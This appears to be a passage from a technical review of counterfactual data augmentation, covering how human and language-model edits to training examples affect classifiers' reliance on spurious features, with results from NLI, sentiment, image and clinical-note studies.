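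Results can also depend on the choice of outside dataset. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models on SNLI or MNLI and tracked their accuracy on seven other datasets during training. After controlling for accuracy on the original task, they found that higher accuracy on one outside dataset sometimes went with higher accuracy on another and sometimes with lower, with no consistent pattern across models. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with similar wording, where guessing gives 50%. Huang and colleagues' result on MNLI is one piece of evidence about sentence pairs, and a different outside dataset might have given another answer.

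A direct test would change one attribute, keep the label, and see whether the prediction changes. A few of the experiments come close. The negation test adds a negation to every hypothesis without affecting the label, and the rewrites did harm there. Sen and colleagues ran two others in 2021, replacing names with other names and words with synonyms. Changing names made almost no difference to any model. Synonyms lowered the hate speech score from 0.93 to 0.85 for the model trained with rewrites, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the model trained without them. For sentiment, the model trained with rewrites lost slightly less.

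The rewritten test reviews are the main evidence on the other side. They reverse many correlations at once, and models trained with rewrites do far better on them. But the same pool of editors wrote both the training and the test rewrites, so some of the gain may come from similarities between the two. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that training on its machine-written edits worked better than training on human edits for most outside data, but human edits did better on human-written test edits, perhaps because the two resemble each other.

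Together, the results suggest that human rewrites reduce a model's reliance on attributes that editors leave unchanged, such as genre, and can increase its reliance on whatever editors use to change the label, such as "not" or "women". An average over outside data mixes these two effects, so estimating worst-case risk would require measuring them separately for each attribute.

### Newer models

BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are both small and old by 2026 standards. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) extended the equal-size comparison to Flan-T5, an instruction-following model from 2022, and to several outside datasets for each task. RoBERTa did slightly better than Flan-T5, and the trends were similar for both models. Human rewrites improved RoBERTa's scores on almost every outside dataset and were more useful overall than machine-written ones.

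The same study also tested ChatGPT on labeling the posts, with a few examples but no further training. It often beat the classifiers trained on rewrites. But it did poorly on a sexism dataset released after its launch, so its training data may have included some of the older test sets.

Boglioni and colleagues trained much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but not on rewrites. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses the human SNLI rewrites from 2019 as out-of-distribution test data for models trained on machine-written edits in several languages. None of these experiments tests whether training on human rewrites would still make a current frontier model more robust.

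## What happens when the edits cover only some features?

If no label-preserving edit varies a spurious attribute, the model can keep using that attribute and fail when its correlation with the label changes. The model may also learn to ignore a core feature that no label-changing edit touches, which lowers its accuracy in every environment.

### A watermark as well as a background

In the earlier example, a core feature matched the label 75% of the time and a spurious attribute matched it 90% of the time. Here the core feature is the animal's shape and the spurious attribute is the ground it stands on. A second spurious attribute, the photographer's watermark, matches the label 85% of the time because one photographer mostly sells pictures of cows and another mostly sells pictures of camels. All three features are independent given the label.

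Suppose an editor makes perfect copies of every picture with grass and with sand but overlooks the watermark. The ground no longer predicts the label. When the shape and the watermark indicate different animals, the watermark matches the label more often, so the model relies on it. If the watermark then always indicates the wrong animal, the model is always wrong, and its worst-case accuracy is 0%, as it was before the edits.

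| Accuracy | No edits | Ground edited | Ground and watermark edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 85% | 75% |
| Ground always wrong | 64% | 85% | 75% |
| Watermark always wrong | 68% | 0% | 75% |
| Both always wrong | 0% | 0% | 75% |

Without edits, the best classifier takes a majority vote of the three clues. If only the watermark becomes misleading, the shape and the ground together can still override it, and accuracy is 68%. If the edits have trained the classifier to ignore the ground, the shape alone can't override the watermark, and accuracy falls to 0%.

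Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a general rule for cases like this, using logistic regression with unlimited data. A feature that matches the label with probability p gets a vote of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for the shape, 2.20 for the ground and 1.73 for the watermark. The classifier adds up the votes. Editing an attribute in every training example sets its vote to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Let s_core be the core feature's vote and U the set of attributes that nobody edited. The classifier is right whenever the core feature is right, whatever the attributes are, if and only if

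$$s_{\text{core}} \;>\; \sum_{j\in U} s_j$$

Editing another attribute makes the right-hand side smaller, so accuracy on the worst combination of attributes never falls. Accuracy on other combinations can fall, as the third row of the table shows.

The edits therefore don't have to cover every attribute. A watermark that matched the label only 70% of the time would have a vote of 0.85, too small to outweigh the shape. But two unedited attributes that each match the label 65% of the time have votes of 0.62 each, which together would outweigh the shape, so an editor has to consider the combined vote of weak attributes before leaving them unedited.

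If the shape and the unedited attributes match the label in every training example, gradient descent instead tends towards a classifier whose votes are proportional to the squared magnitudes of the features. A prominent watermark can then outweigh the shape of a small animal, even though the shape always matches the label. The rule also assumes that every training example has been edited. In Alavi's simulations with half the examples left unedited, the edited attributes kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

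### Several attributes in images

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars, a set of pictures that each show a car, a background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how much accuracy changes, in points, when one or both of them fail to match:

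| Training | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Resampled to balance backgrounds | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Resampled to balance objects | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| An existing editing method | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |

Resampling the data to remove one correlation made the model rely far more on the other. The editing method almost eliminated reliance on the object but barely changed the gap for the background. In all three cases, the model did better than an ordinarily trained model when neither attribute matched, which fits Alavi's result that the worst combination doesn't get worse.

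Li and colleagues also found an attribute that an editor could easily overlook. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it often predicted "carton". Adding a watermark to the carton pictures raised accuracy on them by 12 to 16 percentage points even for CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet.

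Editing backgrounds or textures in the training data seemed to make this worse. After either edit, a watermark raised recognition of cartons by 36 points, up from 30. But the test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the increase amounts to three pictures. The watermark's effect on overall accuracy hardly changed.

Alavi provides cleaner evidence, using images assembled from separate layers so that every edit is exact. In one experiment, networks classified pictures of cats and dogs with four added attributes: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each attribute matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks with edits to every subset of the four. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on data like the training set and 0% on the worst combination of attributes. Editing all four attributes raised accuracy on the worst combination to 70.9%. But when one attribute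 pointed to the right label and an unedited one pointed to the wrong label, training with edits to the first lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average.

Alavi then doubled the number of attributes to eight and edited only the original four. When only the other four misled the model, accuracy was 42.4 points lower than without edits. Learning to ignore some attributes evidently did not teach the network to ignore attributes in general.

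The effect was smaller for a pretrained network and real photographs of birds, where the background matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. Editing only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Editing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with background edits and to 85.8% with watermark edits. It reached 98.2% when Alavi edited both.

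The remedy is to edit everything at once, but crude edits can interfere with one another. Li and colleagues point out that changing a picture's texture can make a watermark stand out more. Their method, *Last Layer Ensemble*, trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit, plus another layer that estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. On ImageNet, a watermark raised recognition of cartons by 10 points with this method and by 18 points with a single final layer trained on all the edits. The method still requires someone to name the attributes and supply an edit for each.

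### Several biases in text

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of label-changing edits to try to counter several correlations in text. The researchers train several different classifiers on the original data and find the words that matter most to each one. They treat a word as a core feature if most of the classifiers rely on it, and as spurious if only a minority do. A language model breaks the text into short statements of subject, verb and object, rewrites those that contain core words so that the label changes, and keeps those that contain spurious words. The method also swaps gendered words and shuffles or deletes some of the remaining statements. The language model then turns the result back into prose.

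With BERT, this raised accuracy on ordinary test data from 91.5% to 95.4% for film reviews and from 86.2% to 90.1% for SNLI. On human-rewritten film reviews, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2%, though an earlier automatic method had reached 86.1%. On two tests of gender stereotypes, where 50 is ideal, BERT scored 51.4 and 52.0 after further pretraining on the edited reviews, compared with 58.6 and 59.7 after pretraining on the original reviews alone.

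These results don't settle whether correcting one bias strengthens another, because Jin and colleagues measured stereotypes and accuracy in separately trained models and did not leave out one kind of edit at a time. The majority vote can also only find correlations that some classifiers use and most don't. All the classifiers learn from the same data, so they may all rely on "horror" as a sign of a bad review. The method would then treat "horror" as a core word and might rewrite it along with the verdict, leaving the old correlation in place. Jin and colleagues add that they have not tested other biases, such as racial bias, and that their list of gendered words covers only two genders.

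### Core features that no edit changes

With label-changing edits, the editor doesn't have to list spurious attributes but can still miss core features. In an example from Joshi and He, a premise describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction. If all the edits are of this kind, a model trained on them may learn to compare only the verbs, and then miss the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children".

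They analyse the problem with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it determines the averages of the core features x_r and the spurious features x_s:

$$x_r\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\ \sigma_r^2 I),\qquad x_s\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I)$$

The two kinds of feature play the same role in the training data, so least-squares regression puts weight on both. Now let an editor flip the label of each example and move its core features by −2yμ_r, from the average of one class to the average of the other, without changing x_s. Over the originals and edits together,

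$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_s] = \tfrac12\mu_s - \tfrac12\mu_s = 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[x_r x_s^{\top}] = \tfrac12\mu_r\mu_s^{\top} - \tfrac12\mu_r\mu_s^{\top} = 0$$

When the edits cover every spurious feature, those features no longer correlate with the label or with the core features, so regression assigns them zero weight. The fitted model is then the best linear predictor that uses only core features, which is the invariant predictor.

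Suppose instead that the editor changes only some of the core features, x_r1, and leaves the others, x_r2, unchanged. The same calculation with x_r2 in place of x_s shows that regression also gives x_r2 no weight, so the model ignores every feature the editor left unchanged, whether spurious or core.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 concerns when such incomplete edits are worse than none. Suppose all variances are 1, and μ_r and μ_s have length 1. Let a be the squared length of the edited part of μ_r, so that a = 1 means complete edits. The error is the mean squared difference between a model's predictions and the invariant predictor's when the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Ordinary training has an error of 1/6, or about 0.167.

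The paper says that incomplete edits do worse than this if a is below about 0.767. However, its proof omits a term. Edited and unedited core features both depend on the label, so they correlate with each other, and the calculation in the appendix leaves this out. With the term restored, the error after incomplete edits is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

which is greater than 1/6 if a is below 0.5. For a = 0.3 the error is 0.269, so the edits do harm by either threshold. For a = 0.7 it is 0.088, and they help, contrary to the printed threshold.

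An independent analysis supports the figure of 0.5. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the loss of unedited core features *myopia*. They measure the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the ideal classifier. With Joshi and He's numbers, the cosine is 1/√2 for ordinary training and √a for incomplete edits, and these are equal at a = 0.5.

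However, Proposition 1 does not cover the worst case. The next table gives each predictor's accuracy under the same model, with the sign of its output taken as the predicted label. In the last column, the spurious features are as informative as in training but point to the wrong label.

| Training | As in training | Spurious features unrelated to label | Spurious features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
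| Ordinary | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Incomplete edits, a = 0.3 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Incomplete edits, a = 0.7 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Complete edits | 84% | 84% | 84% |

With a = 0.3, the edits lose five points if the old correlation disappears and gain 21 if it reverses. Incomplete label-changing edits can therefore look useless on an outside dataset and still improve the worst case. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found no benefit on MNLI, where the correlations from SNLI have probably weakened more often than reversed.

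Fan and colleagues try to recover the neglected core features by adding two constraints to training. One favours features that predict the label in the same way in the original and edited data. The other makes the model represent the incidental content of an example and its rewrite similarly. They report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on data from other sources. In the linear model, though, unedited core features and spurious features both predict the label in the original data and stop predicting it in the augmented data, so comparing the two datasets could not distinguish them. The gains probably depend on real editors changing different features in different examples.

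### Training on one type of edit

To test the theory on real rewrites, Joshi and He sorted the human edits of SNLI by type. *Lexical* edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, *insertions* only add words, and *phrase* edits replace a short phrase. The remaining types change a quantity, change a negation or only delete words. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 rewrites of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs of each type:

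| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase edits | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on lexical edits or on insertions raised accuracy on that same type by more than four points. On types missing from the training data, accuracy was lower than with ordinary pairs in 11 of 15 cases. The largest loss was 14 points on negation, measured on only 80 examples, but training on insertions also lowered accuracy by 7 points on 406 lexical examples. Training on phrase edits gave better results on other types, perhaps because replacing a phrase often includes the changes that define the narrower types.

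They repeated the experiment with BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions that Khashabi and colleagues had edited. Here, training on edits alone did no better than guessing, so they used 9,427 examples and made only 683 of them edits of the chosen type:

| Training data | Lexical | Negation | Phrase | Quantity | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.8% | 62.6% | 69.0% | 61.0% | 57.1% |
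| Lexical edits | 77.4% | 64.3% | 80.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Negation edits | 63.2% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 61.8% | 65.4% |
| Phrase edits | 72.3% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 70.0% | 64.9% |

This time accuracy on edit types missing from training was higher than with ordinary training in 10 of 12 cases. Only training on negation edits lowered accuracy, by two to three points on lexical and phrase edits. The improvement was probably partly because ordinary questions made up most of the training data and kept the other core features useful. The same happened with SNLI when Joshi and He trained on 7,000 pairs, only a tenth of them rewrites. Training on insertions no longer hurt accuracy on lexical or negation edits, but its advantage on new insertions shrank to about one point.

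Diluting the edits with ordinary examples has a drawback in the linear model too. It restores the weight of both unedited core features and spurious ones, since nothing in the data distinguishes the two. More varied edits don't have this drawback. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 SNLI examples and added one type of edit at a time, accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types.

Collecting more edits of the same kinds is less useful. With SNLI, accuracy on MNLI levelled off as the number of rewrites grew, so ordinary pairs overtook them. With BoolQ, edits and ordinary questions gave about the same scores on another question-answering dataset at 1,000 examples, but the scores for edits then fell as their number grew. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to a few types of edit.

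A narrow set of edits can also create or strengthen spurious correlations. Besides the link between negation and contradiction, the rewrites strengthened a link between word overlap and entailment. Among pairs where the premise contained over 90% of the hypothesis's words, a larger share were entailments after the rewriting than before. It is less clear how much this harmed the model, because accuracy on test pairs with high overlap but no entailment was below 10% with or without the rewrites and so had little room to fall.

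### A sarcastic reviewer

An editor can know about an attribute, vary it over all its values and still leave out some counterfactuals. Mouli and colleagues show this with product reviews, where the label is whether a review is helpful and the spurious attribute is whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine reviewers in ten are straightforward and the tenth is sarcastic:

| Reviewer | Liked the product | Disliked it |
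|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

Suppose an editor wants to know how a helpful review with a positive tone would read if the reviewer had felt differently about the product. If likes and dislikes are equally common, there is a 90% chance that the reviewer is straightforward and liked the product, in which case the counterfactual has a negative tone. There is a 10% chance that the reviewer is sarcastic and disliked it, in which case the counterfactual has a neutral tone. An editor who always assumes the likeliest reading writes only the negative version. The model learns that positive and negative reviews with the same content are equally helpful, but its prediction for a neutral version can be anything.

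Mouli and colleagues call such an editor, whether a person or a program, a *context-guessing machine*. They prove that its edits never impose more invariance than the full set of counterfactuals and sometimes impose less. So it isn't enough to produce one version for each value of the attribute, which meets the requirement of Wang and Veitch's Theorem 9 only in name.

In this example, the problem arises only if neutral reviews are missing or rare in the training data. Only a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product writes a neutral review, so an editor who saw one would guess correctly and write a positive copy. Training on that pair would link the two tones. The omission therefore matters most when sarcastic reviewers appear mainly after deployment.

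The proposed remedy is for editors to draw a reading at random according to its probability, or to write a version for every likely reading, instead of relying on the most likely one. With random draws, about one positive review in ten would get a neutral copy. Instructions for human editors could include "assume this reviewer is being sarcastic". But someone has to think of sarcasm first and estimate how common it is. If only one reviewer in 1,000 were sarcastic, random draws would produce very few neutral copies.

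### Looking for what the edits missed

One way to find missing attributes is to try many candidate edits on a trained model. Alavi measures how much each edit changes the model's score, compares this with harmless changes such as mirroring the picture, and retrains on the edits that matter. The process repeats until no candidate stands out. Counting changed predictions instead can miss attributes, because when several attributes predict the same answer, changing one may not alter the prediction. With eight attributes, a test based on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight. Neither test can find an attribute that isn't on the list of candidates. Replacing the animal also changes the score, so a separate check has to reject edits to core features.

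A model's mistakes can suggest which attributes to edit. Alavi's second method compares pictures that the model gets wrong, or only just right, with those it gets right most confidently. Other AI models describe both groups and turn the differences into hypotheses. The method correctly identified the background and the watermark in the bird pictures, and both attributes in UrbanCars. In one run, it found the watermark only after the model was retrained on pictures with edited backgrounds. Even when the attributes are known, the results depend on how the edits are made. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1% with exact edits but only to 72.0% with generated ones. The method also depends on informative mistakes, and a model makes few of them if an attribute almost always matches the label.

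Some methods use the mistakes a model makes early in training, because models are thought to learn spurious attributes first. Li and colleagues found that this works poorly with several attributes. After one pass through UrbanCars, the classifier's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the second object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Using mistakes from the first pass reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, and using those from the second pass did the opposite.

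Alternatively, a model can generate small changes to a picture that alter the classifier's prediction, and a person can judge them, so nobody has to name an attribute in advance. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a human teacher compares the original and changed pictures side by side and decides whether to add the changed one to the training data. But most of the experiments replaced the human with a network trained on data without the artificial correlation, and anyone who had such data could train the classifier on it directly.

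Comparing a classifier's results on original and edited images can also reveal reliance on a spurious attribute that ordinary accuracy hides. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers on data in which the X-ray's view was correlated with fluid around the lungs. As the correlation grew stronger, the classifiers' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones declined gradually on original images but fell towards chance on versions with the view changed. Such a test covers only the attribute it changes. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that passing tests for known spurious attributes doesn't show that a model uses meaningful features, and that removing those attributes may push the model towards other spurious ones.

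No procedure can find every spurious attribute from the training data alone, so someone has to know which feature defines the label. Suppose the data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand. The labels then fit equally well whether the animal's shape or the ground defines them. A cow-shaped animal on sand should be labeled "cow" if shape defines the label and "camel" if the ground does. Alavi proves that any classifier's accuracies on such pictures under the two definitions add up to 100%, so no classifier can do well under both.

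The corresponding check for core features is to test a model on types of edit it did not train on, as Joshi and He did. They suggest having a language model fill in gaps at many places in a text and asking people to label the results, so that editors' habits no longer determine which features change. This could still miss whatever the language model rarely writes.

If edits are easy to make, it may be simpler to use every plausible one than to search for those that matter. Alavi trained a model on MNLI and tested it on sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. Accuracy was 59.0% with ordinary training, 62.8% with edits selected using the model's mistakes, and 64.7% with all 12 available families of rewrites.

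## Do edits written by language models work better?

In several experiments, edits by language models improved accuracy on outside data about as much as human rewrites did, at far lower cost. But when researchers gave the model little guidance on what to change, the edits often didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Edits worked better when other information, such as patients' medical records or sentences from other reviews, guided each one.

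### How to automate an edit

The simplest method swaps words. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) train a classifier on reviews and list the words with the largest weights. The list can include words like "boring", which express an opinion, and words like "free", which may be there only because free books often got bad reviews. To separate the two kinds, they delete each listed word from a review and look for a review with the opposite label that is nearly identical once one of its own listed words is deleted. For example, "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" match perfectly after the first word of each is deleted. They treat a word as a core feature if its best match has a similarity above 0.95. This selected 32 words for film reviews, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them. A program then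 replaces each core word with an antonym from a dictionary and reverses the label.

Swapping in antonyms doesn't help when the reviewer's opinion isn't expressed in a single word. In one example, a reviewer writes that they unfortunately had to rent a console to play a game, but can't wait to buy the game for another console. The program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" and labeled the result negative, though the reviewer still loves the game.

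*Infilling* replaces whole phrases. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, each marked with the kind of difference between them, such as a negation or a changed quantity. A user can choose the kind of change and leave blanks where it should go, and the model fills them in. A filter removes edits to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. The edits don't target a particular label, and 40% to 63% of them kept the original one, depending on the task. People therefore had to label every edit, which took about 70% less effort than writing the edits by hand.

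*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) does without human labelers. It uses a classifier's gradients to find the words that most affect the classifier's prediction, and blanks them out. The language model T5 then fills the blanks to suit a new label. Training on ordinary labeled examples teaches T5 to restore the missing words when given the right label, and penalizes it for producing them when given a wrong one. The penalty raised the share of edits with the intended label from 42% to 69%. The classifier then discards any edit that it labels differently. Like COBA's classifiers, however, this one learned from the original data, so it may wrongly pick out "horror" as a core word and then keep an edit that changes the genre.

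In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) give the language model ideas from other texts. They use human rewrites to train a search tool that looks through 8 million sentences from reviews for ones with the opposite verdict. For a review that calls a sequel opaque and boring, it found "The most delightful trailer ever". GPT-3 then gets the original review, key words from the retrieved sentences, four examples, and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers. No classifier checks the results, and when Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of the edited film reviews by hand, 41% had the wrong label.

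*NeuroCounterfactuals* drops the requirement that edits be minimal. It extracts the things a sentence mentions, such as the game console, and requires the new sentence to mention them too. A version of GPT-2 trained only on positive reviews, or only on negative ones, writes the new sentence. In the example of the rented console, the reviewer now "can't recommend it". Allowing larger edits makes the text more natural, but only about half the edits in a small sample reversed the reviewer's verdict.

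Larger language models need less machinery. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, split the premise of an SNLI sentence pair into phrases and ask GPT-3 to replace one phrase so that a given new label applies. Simple rules then remove edits that rely on negation or make the two sentences overlap too much, the two shortcuts that human rewrites of SNLI had strengthened. Last, a strong model already trained on the task, the *teacher*, compares the new premise P′ with the old premise P:

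$$\Delta = p(l'\mid P', H) - p(l'\mid P, H)$$

Here l′ is the intended label and H is the hypothesis. An edit that raises the teacher's probability for the intended label from 5% to 90% has a Δ of 0.85. The method keeps edits with a large Δ, and it produced about 75,000 of them.

### More text, or better text?

Edits also make the training set larger, so a fair comparison adds the same amount of ordinary text to the baseline. For sentiment, Wu and colleagues compared 4,000 original sentences plus 2,000 edits with 6,000 originals. The edits raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7% on one set of tweets and from 84.8% to 86.4% on another. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, accuracy rose by half a point or less. People had labeled the edits, so these results don't show whether automatically labeled edits would help. For sentence pairs and for recognizing duplicate questions, a pilot study suggested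 that randomly chosen edits might be no better than more ordinary data, so the researchers targeted particular patterns, such as prepositions.

Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 examples of different kinds to the IMDb film reviews. With the language model DeBERTa as the classifier, accuracy was:

| Added to the training data | Tweets | Short film reviews | Yelp | Human-rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
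| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-3 edits | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3 edits guided by search | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Human rewrites | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |

The second row's result, which makes edits look very good, is odd. The new reviews were correctly labeled and made up only about 7% of the data, so they shouldn't have lowered accuracy on short film reviews by 11 points. Something about the sample, such as an uneven mix of ratings, may be responsible. The comparison between the two kinds of GPT-3 edits is more reliable. Search added more than two points on tweets and on short film reviews and made almost no difference on the other two tests.

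Guidance mattered more for sentence pairs. Dixit and colleagues added about 9,500 edits to MNLI and tested the model on HANS, a set of pairs designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. Accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with edits from GPT-3 alone and 72.6% when search guided GPT-3's edits. GPT-3 alone added or changed a negation in 1,400 edits, twice as many as with search. Human editors had the same habit, and it may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Adding new pairs instead of edits gave 70.9% on HANS. On SNLI, the new pairs did slightly better than the guided edits (84.9% against 84.3%), which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that ordinary pairs are hard to beat.

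The other results control for training set size less well. Wen and colleagues compared their edits with synonym replacement and back-translation, which also make one altered copy of each example. With a small BERT model trained on 20,000 SNLI pairs, accuracy on MNLI was 63.0% without copies, 64.1% with synonyms and 69.7% with their edits. But synonym replacement and back-translation add little new content. A test with another 20,000 real pairs would have been more informative, and easy to run because SNLI is large enough. With the largest classifier, word replacements that kept the label did slightly better than their edits for sentiment on Yelp, at 96.2% against 95.6%.

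Chen and colleagues report gains of six points on stress tests for natural language inference and two points on data from other sources. They compared these models with ones trained without augmentation, so some of the gain could come from training on more text.

Wang and Culotta tested their word swaps on human-rewritten reviews rather than on other sources. Accuracy on rewritten film reviews rose from 61.5% to 74.4%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 81.6% to 74.2%. Cutting the augmented data back to the original size changed accuracy by less than four points, so size explains little of the gain. When people picked 282 core words from the whole vocabulary, accuracy on rewritten reviews reached 85.7%, close to the 86.9% achieved with 1,700 human rewrites. Accuracy on the original reviews was still four points lower than with the human rewrites.

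### People against programs

In the table from Dixit and colleagues, guided GPT-3 edits beat human rewrites on all three outside datasets, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, but did two points worse on human-rewritten reviews. The gains came despite the many wrong labels, so varied wording may have made up for some of the errors.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* found a smaller difference when every training set had 8,173 sentences, about 2,200 of them edits:

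| Edits in the training data | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Word swaps | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Looser rewrites | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Human rewrites | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The figures are averages over 30 training runs, and most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Human rewrites had their clearest advantage on Twitter. The looser rewrites also raised accuracy by almost two points on short film reviews from SST-2, but that result is less convincing because the models that wrote the rewrites had been trained on SST-2, including its test reviews.

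For sentence pairs, Wen and colleagues' automatic edits beat human ones by 3.4 points on MNLI with the small BERT model, but by only 0.4 points with a large RoBERTa model. The program could edit all 20,000 training pairs, whereas people had rewritten only a subset. Being able to edit more pairs is a practical advantage, but these results don't show that each automatic edit is better than a human one.

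Chen and colleagues compared the edits themselves by asking crowd workers to label about 500 of them without seeing the originals. The workers chose the intended label for 83.1% of GPT-3's filtered edits and 82.6% of human ones. People were better at turning entailments into contradictions, succeeding 86% of the time compared with 79% for GPT-3. When GPT-3 failed, it tended to write a neutral statement. People often just added a negation, which is reliable but creates the shortcut described earlier.

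*People Make Better Edits* favoured human rewrites overall, so taken together the comparisons don't give either kind of editor a consistent lead.

Dixit and colleagues also used the search tool to help people write edits. Crowd workers who saw sentences from the tool wrote more varied edits than those who didn't, but they changed more of the text.

### The note another caregiver would have written

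Nearly all these methods produce edits that change the label. Feder and colleagues worked on edits that preserve it, and their study of clinical notes is closer to the setting of Lemma 1.

The hard part is knowing what another caregiver would have written about the same patient. Suppose caregiver B mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, while caregiver A rarely does. A language model that imitates B from B's notes alone may invent a high reading for A's patient, because B's patients and B's style are mixed up in the notes. Feder and colleagues therefore use *auxiliary data* M, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume that

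$$X(c) \perp C \mid M$$

The assumption is that, once we know a patient's auxiliary data, the note caregiver c would have written doesn't depend on which caregiver the patient actually had. This fails if, for instance, a hospital sends its sickest patients to caregiver B for reasons nobody recorded.

One of their two methods matches each note with notes the desired caregiver wrote about patients with similar auxiliary data, then prompts a language model to rewrite the original in the style of those notes. Because the patients are similar, differences between the notes are more likely to be stylistic.

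The main clinical results use the other method, *difference-in-differences*, which economists use to estimate the effects of policies. It relies on the fact that each hospital stay produces several notes. Caregiver A wrote both the last progress note and the discharge summary for patient i. Patient j had similar medications and laboratory results, and A wrote j's progress note too, but B wrote j's discharge summary. If x stands for the numerical representation of a discharge summary and x_pre for that of the earlier progress note, the estimate of B's summary for patient i is

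$$\hat{x}_i(B) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + (x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}})$$

Suppose one of these numbers is 2 in i's progress note, 3 in j's progress note and 7 in j's discharge summary. The estimate for i is then 2 + (7 − 3) = 6. Copying j's summary would give 7, which includes the difference of 1 between the two patients before B was involved. Subtracting the number in j's progress note removes that difference. The method assumes that B's involvement would have changed i's record by the same amount as it changed j's.

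The main clinical results therefore use edited representations rather than rewritten prose. These don't have to be fluent, because no one has to read them, but a doctor can't check them for mistakes.

### Results at other hospitals

Feder and colleagues trained on notes from a hospital in Boston and tested on notes from other hospitals. The Boston notes come from a public collection of more than 2 million notes by about 3,500 professionals. One task was to find mentions of medical conditions. Compared with ordinary training, the edits raised *precision* (the share of the model's findings that are correct) by more than 7 points and *recall* (the share of the true mentions that it finds) by more than 8, averaged over five runs. The edits also did better than reweighting and three other methods meant to make models robust.

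For comparison, they asked a language model to generate more examples without matching or difference-in-differences. These naive edits were the only ones that improved results on notes from the original hospital. At other hospitals, the naive edits beat ordinary training on this task but did worse than all the robust methods.

The appendix gives full figures for another task, spotting private information that remains in a note after names, dates and the like have been removed. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

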